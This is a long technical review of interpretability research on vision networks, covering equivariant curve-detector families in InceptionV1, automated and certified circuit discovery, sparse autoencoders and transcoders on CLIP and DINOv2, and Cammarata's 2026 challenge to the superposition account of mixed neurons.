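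The curve detectors are rotated copies of one feature, and the two dog pathways are mirror images. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many such families. In the early layers, copies often differ in angle or color. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs more common. Some families are looser, such as detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted dogs.

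The general property is called equivariance. A function *f* is equivariant if transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output:

*f*(*gx*) = *g* *f*(*x*)

Here *g* could be a rotation by 90 degrees. On the left, *g* rotates the image. On the right, it moves each activation to the neuron for the new angle. So if an arch excites one neuron, the same arch turned on its side should excite the neuron for sideways arches by the same amount.

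This lets a reader predict weights before looking at them. If *T* rotates a feature, the weights should satisfy

*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*))

with the grid of weights rotated as well. The simplified grid for the arch, turned 90 degrees clockwise, becomes

```
0  0  1  0  0
0  0  0  1  0
0  0  0  1  0
0  0  0  1  0
0  0  1  0  0
```

and this should connect the small and large detectors for curves shaped like a closing parenthesis. With four angles in each layer, there are 4 × 4 = 16 grids connecting small detectors to large ones. The rule implies that only the difference in angle matters, so a reader who has seen the four grids leading into one large detector can predict the other twelve.

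The real weights follow this rule only approximately. Olah and colleagues illustrate it with four curve detectors chosen for their clean weights and even spacing, and they warn that some members of a family may have slightly different wiring or exceptions. The rule still saves a lot of work, and it also covers circuits that create or remove the dependence on angle. For example, some detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, and their angle comes from the positions of their weights. A circle detector removes the dependence by combining curve detectors at every angle.

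Olah and colleagues tested whether they had identified the families correctly by training a new network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur much like those in InceptionV1. The design required rotated copies, but training determined which features were copied. The prediction was successful but not precise, because the researchers matched the features by eye.

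*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) explains mathematically why such copies appear. Suppose, for example, that a network gives the same output for every image and its mirror image. Flipping all its filters then produces a second network that computes the same function. If only one set of weights can compute that function, apart from the order of the neurons, the second network must be the first with its neurons reordered. So every neuron must have a mirrored partner or be its own mirror image.

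The result depends on this near-uniqueness of the weights, which mathematicians have proved for a large class of networks but only conjecture for others. It also requires the symmetry to hold for the whole network. Mirrored pairs may persist into later layers of InceptionV1 than rotated copies do because a photograph of a dog is just as natural when mirrored, while dogs are rarely upside down.

### Do the same features appear in other networks?

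A circuit found in one model is more useful if universality holds, because researchers could then build something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it. Otherwise, they would have to start again with each new model.

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They also found some of these low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes instead of objects. *Curve Detectors* reports curve-detecting neurons in every vision model its researchers explored in detail. Similarity across models is least controversial in the first layer, where every vision model considered in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* has mostly edge filters and color-contrast detectors.

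An unexpected quirk shared by different models is more persuasive evidence that they learn similar features than an expected one. Curve detectors in many models, including some trained on Places365, also respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Nobody knows why, though wheel spokes and clock markings are possible causes. The researchers mention weak evidence of the same preference in a neuron from a macaque's visual cortex.

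Olah and colleagues call their evidence for universality anecdotal. They note that two neurons can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as the texture of fur and the body of a dog. A proper test would identify several features in many networks and then check whether the same weights connect them. The examples above mostly compare features, so they support universality for low-level features much better than for circuits or anything in the later layers.

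### Letting a program find the circuit

Finding circuits by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) calls the circuits found by hand a promising template and extracts circuits by removing connections. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracts a circuit this way for each of AlexNet's 1,000 labels. The median circuit needed 5 percent of the connections to reach 85 percent of the unpruned network's score on a test of whether the circuit can replace the full network.

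*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from language model research to vision transformers. In a transformer, each attention head and each of the small networks between attention steps adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. Because the outputs are added together, a program can change what one component contributes to one later component and leave everything else alone. Each such connection is called an edge.

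The program works as follows:

1. Take 128 photographs of one class that the model classifies correctly, and make a copy of each with the object cut out and plausible background painted in.
2. Run the model on the originals, but replace the signal on one edge with the signal from the copies.
3. If the logit for the class barely changes, leave that edge replaced. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the other edges. The ones that still carry the original signal are the circuit.

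Suppose a component receives signals of 3, 2 and 1 from three earlier components on the original photograph, and 0.5, 2 and 0.2 on the copy. Replacing the second signal with its value from the copy changes nothing, so that edge isn't carrying information about the object. Replacing the first lowers the total from 6 to 3.5, so the program will probably keep that edge.

Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model performs nearly as well with only that circuit carrying the original signal. In a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10 percent of the edges kept nearly perfect accuracy. The best competing method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Circuits for related classes also overlapped more than circuits for unrelated ones. For example, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many edges with each other but few with the circuit for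 a revolver.

The accuracy figure covers only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would get a perfect score on zebras. But when the researchers combined the circuits for two classes, the combination could tell the classes apart without further training, which is evidence that the circuits don't just give the same label to every image. The paper's main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class, but its appendix lists settings for only 20, so it's hard to tell how broad the evidence is.

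Running the program again on different photographs of the same class gives a somewhat different circuit. The overlap, calculated as in Network Dissection but with edges instead of pixels, is 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues think the model has several routes to the same answer and should be described by a distribution of circuits instead of a single correct one. That is plausible, but small differences between the photographs could also lead a search that removes edges one at a time to different circuits.

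### Using a circuit to change the answer

A stronger test of a circuit is whether changing it has the expected effect. Żukowska and colleagues tried this on OpenCLIP, which is known to sometimes change its answer when a word is printed on a photograph. They looked for the circuit that carries the word's influence by comparing photographs with and without the text. For each component, they averaged the difference between the two cases to get a direction for the text, then subtracted that direction from the component's output wherever it was present.

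The table gives averages over 13 words that had worked well as attacks, before and after this change.

| Position of text | Attack success (%) | Accuracy with text (%) | Accuracy without text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the image | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Small, repeated | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

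The researchers report results at the strength of change that reduces attack success by 90 percent, so the loss of ordinary accuracy is more informative than the fall in attack success. Accuracy drops by about one percentage point for text on the image and seven for text along the border. Changing the same number of randomly chosen edges didn't have the same effect, so the choice of edges matters.

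This is good evidence that the circuit carries the influence of the text, but it's less clear that anyone understands the circuit. The program lists connections between components without describing what each component computes. Żukowska and colleagues suggest filling this gap by combining their method with the study of neurons. The automated method saves the work of finding a circuit, but much of the work on the curve detectors came after the circuit had been found.

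### Guaranteeing a stable circuit

A circuit that changes when someone swaps a few example photographs may reflect those photographs more than the class. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with a procedure that works with any circuit discovery method. It deletes each example photograph with probability 0.6, finds a circuit from the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. The final circuit keeps only the components that appear in more than 95 percent of those circuits.

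The guarantee comes from the deletions. If someone swaps one photograph, the swap can affect a run only when that photograph survives, which happens 40 percent of the time. A component that was in 95 percent of the circuits will therefore still be in at least 55 percent, which is a majority. In general, with deletion probability *p* and threshold τ, the guarantee covers

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

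added, removed or swapped photographs, with 99.9 percent confidence. For *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the ratio is 1.17, so *r* is 1. To cover five changes at the same threshold, the procedure would have to delete about 89 percent of the photographs in every run, which leaves little to find a circuit from when there are few examples.

In their main vision experiments, Anani and colleagues look for circuits of channels in ResNet-101. They test a class's circuit by zeroing every channel outside it and measuring how often the network still labels images of that class correctly. On ImageNet, the best ordinary circuits kept 70 percent of the channels and were right 83 percent of the time. The best certified circuits kept 34 percent and were right 95 percent of the time. For the class "digital watch", the certified circuit kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped those that respond to hands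 and wrists.

The circuits are more accurate than the full network they are supposed to explain, which is right only 78 percent of the time. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits score 94 percent and the full network scores 7 percent. Anani and colleagues argue that the circuits do better because they leave out misleading features. But removing channels that support other labels also makes the circuit's own label more likely for any image, and a score based on one class can't separate these explanations. Testing how often a watch circuit labels images of other things "watch" would help.

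A stable result can still be wrong. Guided Backprop's heat maps were very stable in the randomization tests because they depended so little on the network. A certified circuit for the watch class could include a neuron for wrists if nearly all the example photographs showed watches being worn. The guarantee is useful because it rules out dependence on one odd photograph, but it doesn't show that the circuit represents the class.

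### How much of a network can people read?

The usual objection to reading weights by hand is that it takes too long. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months, but they say most purposes don't require such detailed study. They understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and think this is usually possible for a family of neurons.

In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. This estimate is the researchers' own judgment, and *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* says that many neurons got only a few minutes of attention. Some neurons as early as the fifth layer have no simple description. Olah also wrote in his slides that nobody fully understands any non-trivial network, and proposed InceptionV1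 as the obvious one to try.

The published circuits are also somewhat tidier than is typical, since the researchers say they picked some examples for clarity. As a check, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* lets readers click on any neuron it covers and see its connections to the 50 neurons it is most strongly linked to in each neighboring layer. This makes it hard to hide a strong weight that doesn't fit the explanation, but it doesn't address the weak weights. A thousand weights of 0.01 can contribute as much as ten weights of 1, and Olah and colleagues say the curve detectors have many small weights whose role they don't understand. Some of these may provide the robustness to color and texture that the hand-written version lacks.

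Polysemantic neurons are a more serious obstacle, and Olah and colleagues call them a major challenge for the whole approach. In one of their circuits, the next layer spreads the signal from a pure car detector over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later retraining experiments have reinterpreted this case, but polysemantic neurons make weights ambiguous whatever their cause. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a positive weight from it to a later neuron could be there to pass on information about cats, cars or both.

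## Sparse autoencoders trained on vision models

If polysemantic neurons make weights ambiguous, researchers can look for units that are easier to interpret than neurons. One method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the original network, whose weights stay fixed. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually with many more entries than the layer has neurons, and reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each entry represents one feature, even where the neurons mix several.

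### One patch through the dictionary

Let *x* be the vector for one image patch at some layer. The encoder turns it into a longer vector *z*, with one activation per dictionary entry, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

*E* and *D* are weight matrices, and each column of *D* is the direction of one entry. The vector *b* is usually close to the average activation, so the entries describe how a patch differs from a typical one. Training adjusts all of these to lower

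loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σₖ *z*ₖ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, weighted by λ. The directions are fixed at length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making *z* smaller and the directions longer.

As a small example, the dictionary can be the triangle of directions from the discussion of superposition, with A = (1, 0) for snouts, B = (−0.5, 0.87) for fur and C = (−0.5, −0.87) for grass. The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, and *b* and *c* are zero. For a patch with *x* = (2.1, 0.3), the dot products with the three directions are 2.1, −0.79 and −1.31, which ReLU turns into 2.1, 0 and 0. The autoencoder therefore encodes the patch as "snout, 2.1" and reconstructs it as (2.1, 0), with a squared error of 0.09.

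A different encoder could reconstruct the patch almost exactly as 2.27 of A plus 0.35 of B. Which description has the lower loss depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.30 for the snout alone and 0.26 for the snout with a little fur. At λ = 0.5, it is 1.14 for the snout alone and 1.31 for the pair. A heavier penalty therefore gives a simpler description and a worse reconstruction, and we can't tell from the loss whether the patch really contains a little fur.

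The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain nonzero. Many newer designs avoid this with a TopK rule, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

The trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction is severe in practice. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for every layer of a CLIP vision transformer, each with 49,152 entries for vectors of 768 numbers. After most layers, an average of 1,100 to 2,100 entries were active at once, and the reconstructions captured about 98 percent of the variance in the activations. After one layer, where the sparsity penalty was five times as large, 718 entries were active and the reconstructions captured 91 percent.

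Dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small use only 12 to 74 entries per token. This CLIP model may need more because it divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can spread a text over 1,024 tokens, so each patch may have to represent more information. A description with a thousand terms is hard to read even if every term is clear. Limiting the number of terms to 64 or 128 shortens the description, but Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic features.

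### Filling the gaps between curve detectors

Researchers usually don't know in advance which features a sparse autoencoder's dictionary should contain. InceptionV1's curve detectors are an exception, because a complete family should cover every angle and the ten known neurons leave gaps. The training loss doesn't refer to curves or angles, so if a dictionary fills those gaps, that is independent evidence that the features it found are real.

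In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained dictionaries on InceptionV1's first five layers, with two to eight times as many entries as inputs. Most image positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce weak activations, so Gorton included more of the strong ones in the training data. Gorton then repeated Cammarata and colleagues' test with drawn curves. Some dictionary features closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded most to curves at angles between those the known detectors prefer.

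A feature that fills a gap between the angles of two curve neurons could just be a blend of those neurons. If both respond weakly to the angle between them, a direction that adds them together will respond to it too, whether or not later layers use that direction as a separate feature. Examining the weights that lead out of the new features would help distinguish these cases.

Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary divided it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more dictionaries with heavier penalties. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but also shows that a dictionary's features depend on λ. Knowledge of curve detectors gave a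 reason to prefer the heavier penalty here, but we lack comparable knowledge for most features.

Other neurons split in less obvious ways. A neuron that detects boundaries with fur on one side was split into a fur-specific boundary detector and a general boundary detector that is broader than the original neuron. A neuron in an earlier layer, which Olah and colleagues couldn't categorize, was split into features for brightness gradients, color contrast and complex line patterns. Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't measure how often such splits succeed.

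### Comparing features with human labels

For vision transformers, researchers have used human labels in place of this kind of prior knowledge. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries on the final class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. They used bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object.

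They scored how well a feature matches a label with F1, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 60 images in the whole set show a striped breast, and a feature is active on 40 images, 30 of which show one. Precision is 30/40 = 0.75, recall is 30/60 = 0.5, and F1 is 0.6. Because a dictionary may split one concept across several features, the procedure can combine up to three. It picks the feature that best matches the label, sets aside the labeled images that feature covers, and looks for another to cover the rest. Combinations consistently matched the labels better than single features did.

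Some matches were convincing, including features for giraffes and for cone-shaped bills. Others were close but inexact. The feature that best matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Features that matched orange upper parts also responded to birds that were orange underneath.

To separate a ball from a tennis court, Klotz and colleagues had an image generator change one thing at a time. After removing failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images that differ in one attribute and 2,534 pairs of scenes that differ in one kind of object. Their second score is

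Δ(added attribute) − Δ(removed attribute)

where Δ is the average change in whether the matching features are active. If the features for an added attribute switch on in half the pairs, Δ is 0.5. If the features for the removed attribute switch off in 30 percent, Δ is −0.3, and the score is 0.8. Untrained dictionaries scored close to zero.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For CLIP on birds, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew, up to 2,048 entries, but their response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but the right size probably depends on the data. The bird set is small, and two of the four dictionary types reconstructed new bird images less accurately as they grew, which suggests overfitting.

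Even the best dictionaries matched the labels much less closely than linear classifiers trained on the same activations. So CLIP and DINOv2 represent many of these attributes in a form a linear classifier can read, but the dictionaries don't give them separate entries.

### Testing the linear representation hypothesis

The case for sparse autoencoders depends on the linear representation hypothesis. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a network's activations are sums over a large set of nearly perpendicular directions, each corresponding to a concept people can understand. A dictionary that recovers those directions should have more entries than dimensions, little overlap between entries, and few active entries at a time. These conditions are purely geometric, so a dictionary could meet all three even if none of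 its entries matched a concept people can name.

Chiaburu and colleagues therefore measured interpretability separately, with a method from language model research:

1. Divide each image into 16 squares and have a model write a caption for each square.
2. Give a language model the captions and a feature's activations for five images that strongly activate it, and ask what the feature detects.
3. Have the language model use its answer to predict the activations for ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones.
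4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The average correlation was about −0.01 with shuffled captions, compared with 0.35 when the same language model and dictionary were used with the correct captions. A survey of 16 people, which covered only two features, gave some support for using a language model in place of a person. Across 14 images, the correlation between the model's scores and people's scores was 0.62, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

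The table summarizes nine combinations of vision model and dataset for each dictionary type. Overlap is 0 for perpendicular entries and 1 for identical ones. Matching pursuit picks entries one at a time, subtracting each from what remains to be explained.

| Dictionary type | Entries active (%) | Variance explained (%) | Overlap | Average interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 50 | 93–99 | 0.21–0.31 | 0.26 |
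| TopK | 20 | 90–99 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8 | 89–99 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.35 |

All three types reconstruct the activations well, but their interpretability scores differ by a factor of four, so good reconstruction is no evidence that people can understand the entries. Chiaburu and colleagues also found no strong correlation between their interpretability score and any of the standard measures, including one that other researchers designed to detect features with a single meaning.

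This is a weaker challenge to the hypothesis itself. The first type of dictionary is hardly sparse, and the other two contain near-duplicate entries, so none of them has the structure that the hypothesis describes. The directions might exist even if these autoencoders didn't find them. The captions also lose information, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, so a low score may reflect a vague caption instead of an unclear feature.

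### Removing features from CLIP

A feature can match a concept without affecting the model's answer. The direct test is to switch off one feature and see whether the prediction changes as the feature's label suggests. Klotz and colleagues edited the images instead and left editing the features to future work.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) removed features in large groups, after sorting them by how much they depend on a patch's surroundings. To sort them, they cropped each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch so that most patches appeared in both crops with identical pixels. Local features stayed active in the same parts of the image, while global features often became active in other parts, even though the content hadn't changed.

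Many global features were active on a few patches that had unusually large activations, often in plain backgrounds. Earlier research had found that vision transformers use these patches to hold information about the whole image. A heat map of a global feature may therefore highlight empty sky because the network stores information there, not because the sky itself is relevant.

The table gives results for two CLIP models after Ro and colleagues subtracted one group's contribution from the final activations. The segmentation score measures overlap with human outlines of objects, and a lower depth error is better.

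| Model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | None | 74.8 | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Global | 75.5 | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Local | 64.9 | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | None | 80.7 | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Global | 82.1 | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Local | 82.9 | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Removing local features badly damaged segmentation, as expected for features that record what is in each part of an image. The classification results are harder to predict from the labels "local" and "global", because removing either group of features improved accuracy in the larger model.

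Ro and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each edited version, so their results, like those of Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, show what information remains, not what the original model used. The local group was also two to six times as large as the global one, so removing it took away much more. Neither the retraining nor the size difference explains why the larger model's accuracy rose, but both make it hard to attribute the drops elsewhere to locality alone.

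### How features move during training

Dictionaries can also help researchers follow a network as it learns. For *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data. They fitted dictionaries to the class token at different layers and stages of training. To decide whether two features were the same, they ranked the same images by each feature's activation and compared the rankings. They counted a feature as migrating if the point where it was easiest to detect moved by more than one layer.

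Most migration happened early in training and went toward earlier layers, with an average shift of about 2.5 layers where the effect was strongest. No more than about 4 percent of the features from any one layer and stage moved toward deeper layers. The deeper layers settled first. A plausible interpretation is that the network first computes a feature in a late layer and then learns to compute it in an earlier one, which leaves later layers free to build on it.

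Features also became more specific. The researchers tracked features from four stages of training, and the number tied to a single ImageNet class rose from 70 of 825 after the first pass to 461 of 1,406 at the end. They saw no relation between how a feature moved and whether it was class-specific.

Järve and colleagues trained only one network per dataset. Part of their method also compares separately trained dictionaries. If these dictionaries can differ by chance, some of the apparent movement may come from them rather than the network.

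### Do two dictionaries agree?

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different dictionaries when they start from different random weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) measures agreement between two dictionaries by finding, for each entry in one, the most similar entry in the other, and averaging the cosine similarities. A score of 1 means that every entry has an exact counterpart. Dictionaries that differ only in their starting weights often score well below 1.

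Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for large vision models, seemed to solve the problem. They require every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of typical activations, which a clustering program finds beforehand. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that all the runs in the original comparison started from the same clusters. The dictionaries were identical before training, so their agreement afterward shows only that training didn't make them diverge.

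When Brzozowski and Chung gave each run its own random start, the advantage disappeared. On a small language model, two archetypal dictionaries were on average about 0.35 apart after training, compared with 0.17 for two ordinary TopK dictionaries, where 0 means full agreement.

Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosine similarity can make unrelated entries look alike when activations lie far from zero. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding (10, 0) to both gives (11, 0) and (10, 1), whose similarity is 0.995. For DINOv2, subtracting the mean reduced the average similarity between cluster centers from 0.298 to about zero.

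In language models, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that a large set of features reappears across runs and a smaller set doesn't, so disagreement between runs doesn't make a whole dictionary arbitrary. The stable set nearly vanished when the dictionaries were trained on a network with random weights. Recurrence is therefore a useful filter for choosing which features to interpret, although the network may not use every recurring feature.

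### Replacing part of the network

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder learns part of the computation. In a vision transformer, it takes the input to the small network that processes each vector after attention, and predicts that network's output from a few active features. A cross-layer transcoder also lets features from earlier layers contribute directly to later outputs. If *z*ᵢ holds the active features at layer *i*, the predicted output at layer *j* is

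*ŷ*ⱼ = Σᵢ≤ⱼ *D*ᵢⱼ*z*ᵢ

where *D*ᵢⱼ is a learned matrix. Researchers can then substitute these predictions for the real outputs and see how much accuracy survives. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, did this for CLIP, keeping 128 active features per vector and leaving attention unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP-B/32.

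| Outputs replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 43.1 | 80.4 |
| Class token only, all 12 layers | 61.7 | 43.4 | 80.9 |
| All vectors, last 5 layers | 62.1 | 43.1 | 80.4 |
| All vectors, last 9 layers | 54.8 | 41.3 | 75.4 |
| All vectors, all 12 layers | 51.1 | 39.1 | 68.9 |

Full replacement kept 83 to 91 percent of the original accuracy. Another CLIP model kept 95 to 99 percent with smaller patches and learned activation thresholds. The nearly perfect result for the class token is less impressive than it looks, because the original network still processes all the patches and attention carries the results to the class token.

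Ordinary transcoders, which use only features from the same layer, did about as well, with 70.1 percent on ImageNet-100 after full replacement. The cross-layer version has the advantage of dividing each output into contributions from particular layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested these contributions in the final layer. On ImageNet-100, removing the largest one lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 percent, while keeping only the largest four left it at 80.6. On COCO, removing the largest lowered the score by only 0.3 points. These tests show which layers are important, but not what their individual features detect.

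## Retraining InceptionV1 to test why neurons mix concepts

The main reason to train a sparse autoencoder is that a network's own neurons seem too mixed to study directly. In vision, that impression comes largely from two cases in InceptionV1. The standard explanation for both is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper that made both cases famous, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread them. He calls this a working hypothesis and supports it with new readings of the old evidence and with versions of InceptionV1 that he trained from scratch.

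### Cats and cars, or V shapes

Neuron 4e:55 is in the last of the five Inception modules that work at 14×14 positions. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that these things share some subtle property, because images optimized to activate the neuron showed eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, according to Gao's (高, 2026) article *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Pointed fox faces, flames, tapering car fronts and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation. On this account, the old optimized images were misleading because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs. Adding whiskers or fur during optimization could raise the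 activation a little further, and researchers mistook these additions for what the neuron detects. The new method keeps the optimization close to the activations that real images produce, and it also shows what lowers the neuron's activation most.

Geirhos and colleagues provide independent reason to distrust the old pictures. They found that optimized images and photographs produce quite different activations in much of InceptionV1. But the new pictures also come from optimization. Making them more like real photographs may remove stray whiskers, but it may also add things that photographs usually contain and the neuron doesn't respond to.

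Both readings predict a strong response to a pointed cat face, so other images have to separate them:

| Test image | If it detects cats and cars separately | If it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | Strong | Strong |
| Flat-fronted van | Strong | Weak |
| V-shaped flame | Weak | Strong |
| V drawn on a blank background | Weak | Strong |
| Ball | Weak | Negative |

The flames and fireboats fit the right-hand column, but they aren't decisive, because a neuron that stores several unrelated features could also store flames. V shapes are also common in photographs (roofs, collars, open books), so someone who expects them will find some among almost any neuron's top images. A drawing of a V would be a better test, since it contains no fur, metal or fire. Cammarata and colleagues used similar drawings to test the curve detectors in 2020, and varying the angle of the V would show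 whether 4e:55 responds in the same orderly way. The V interpretation also has to explain the cats' legs.

### Does anything read the car back out?

The other case is a circuit in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars and little else, and in the next layer its signal seemed to spread over neurons that detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons to save space. This was more striking than a single neuron that mixes concepts, because the network already had a separate car feature and then appeared to combine it with dog features.

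Storing a feature this way is useful only if a later layer can recover it. Suppose a car activates three dog neurons at 0.5 each, while a dog activates one of them at 1. A later neuron that adds up all three, with a bias of −1, gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for the car and 1 − 1 = 0 for the dog. It detects cars even though none of its inputs is a car detector. Superposition therefore predicts that later neurons with weights like these exist, but Cammarata writes that "nothing reads that combination".

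He thinks the dog neurons actually detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as a car seen from the front or a dog looking into the lens. Gao reports that Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and ablate its connections. They found that the "facing the camera" signal later splits between circuits that classify cars and circuits that classify dogs. On this account, the optimized images showed dogs because the training data has many more dogs than cars.

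Because the dispute is about how later layers use the neurons, this is a better test than the V shapes. Superposition predicted specific neurons, and the search didn't find them. How much this counts depends on how thorough the search was. The later layers could also recover the car without a single neuron that has three large weights. Many neurons could each recover a little of it through small weights, and some of the signal does reach the car circuits. One check would be to block every other route for information about cars and see whether the later layers can still distinguish a car facing the camera from a dog facing the camera. If the neurons carry only the direction an object faces, the later layers shouldn't be able to.

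Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example. So there was less evidence for superposition in vision models than its influence suggests. But the lack of published cases doesn't show that such circuits are rare unless people have looked hard for them.

### How neurons grow

Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization*, rather than superposition, as the reason neurons respond to things that look unrelated. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect similar things, and then things similar to those. In Gao's example, a neuron starts with fields of rapeseed, a plant with bright yellow flowers, and extends to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields, and eventually broccoli. In a language model, Cammarata found a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain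 "iy".

A neuron can therefore be "clean" in the sense of the essay's title and still respond to several things. A positive weight from the rapeseed neuron to a later neuron could be there for flowers, dogs or broccoli, so the weights remain ambiguous and hard to read. Cammarata claims that the things a neuron responds to have a discoverable connection, whereas under superposition they share a neuron mainly because they rarely occur together.

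The two accounts lead to different predictions about training. Under recursive generalization, each new thing that excites a neuron should resemble something that already did, whereas under superposition an unrelated feature can appear without any steps in between. The predictions also differ for retraining the same network from new random weights. Cammarata describes superposition as a process with many almost equally good ways to combine features, so the combinations should change between runs. If neurons instead come to respond to concepts similar to those they already detect, similar combinations should recur more often than by chance.

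Cammarata has tried a version of the first test. He retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, followed the least understandable neurons he could find, and saw them expand to what he considers reasonable, adjacent concepts. This is the right kind of evidence, but adjacency is easy to find after the fact. For example, rapeseed and broccoli are closely related plants that both have clusters of small buds, which gives a second, shorter path between them. With enough steps, a person could probably connect most pairs of concepts. The evidence would be more convincing if people could predict a neuron's next extension from an early stage of training, or if they rated the real chains as more natural than chains invented for random pairs.

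### The same size and data with a different architecture

The early researchers found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret in InceptionV1's last layer. Gao gives their estimate as 5 percent. Cammarata thinks that flaws in the architecture made the later layers "overflow", and that weak visualization tools then made them look even worse. So he trained a version of the same size on the same data, with architectural changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He considers 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret, and the rest of the network broadly understandable too.

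Superposition is supposed to result from a shortage of neurons. The network's size and training data didn't change, so the shortage should have been about as bad as before, and neurons should have mixed concepts about as much. Cammarata's account does predict the improvement. Better tools can't explain all of the improvement, because he reports that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it.

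But the last layer has 1,024 neurons for the network's 1,000 labels, enough for one neuron per label, so a shortage of neurons was never an obvious explanation for why neurons there mixed concepts. This supports Cammarata's case about the original network. It also means that a clean last layer in the retrained network is weaker evidence about parts of a network that need many more features than they have neurons.

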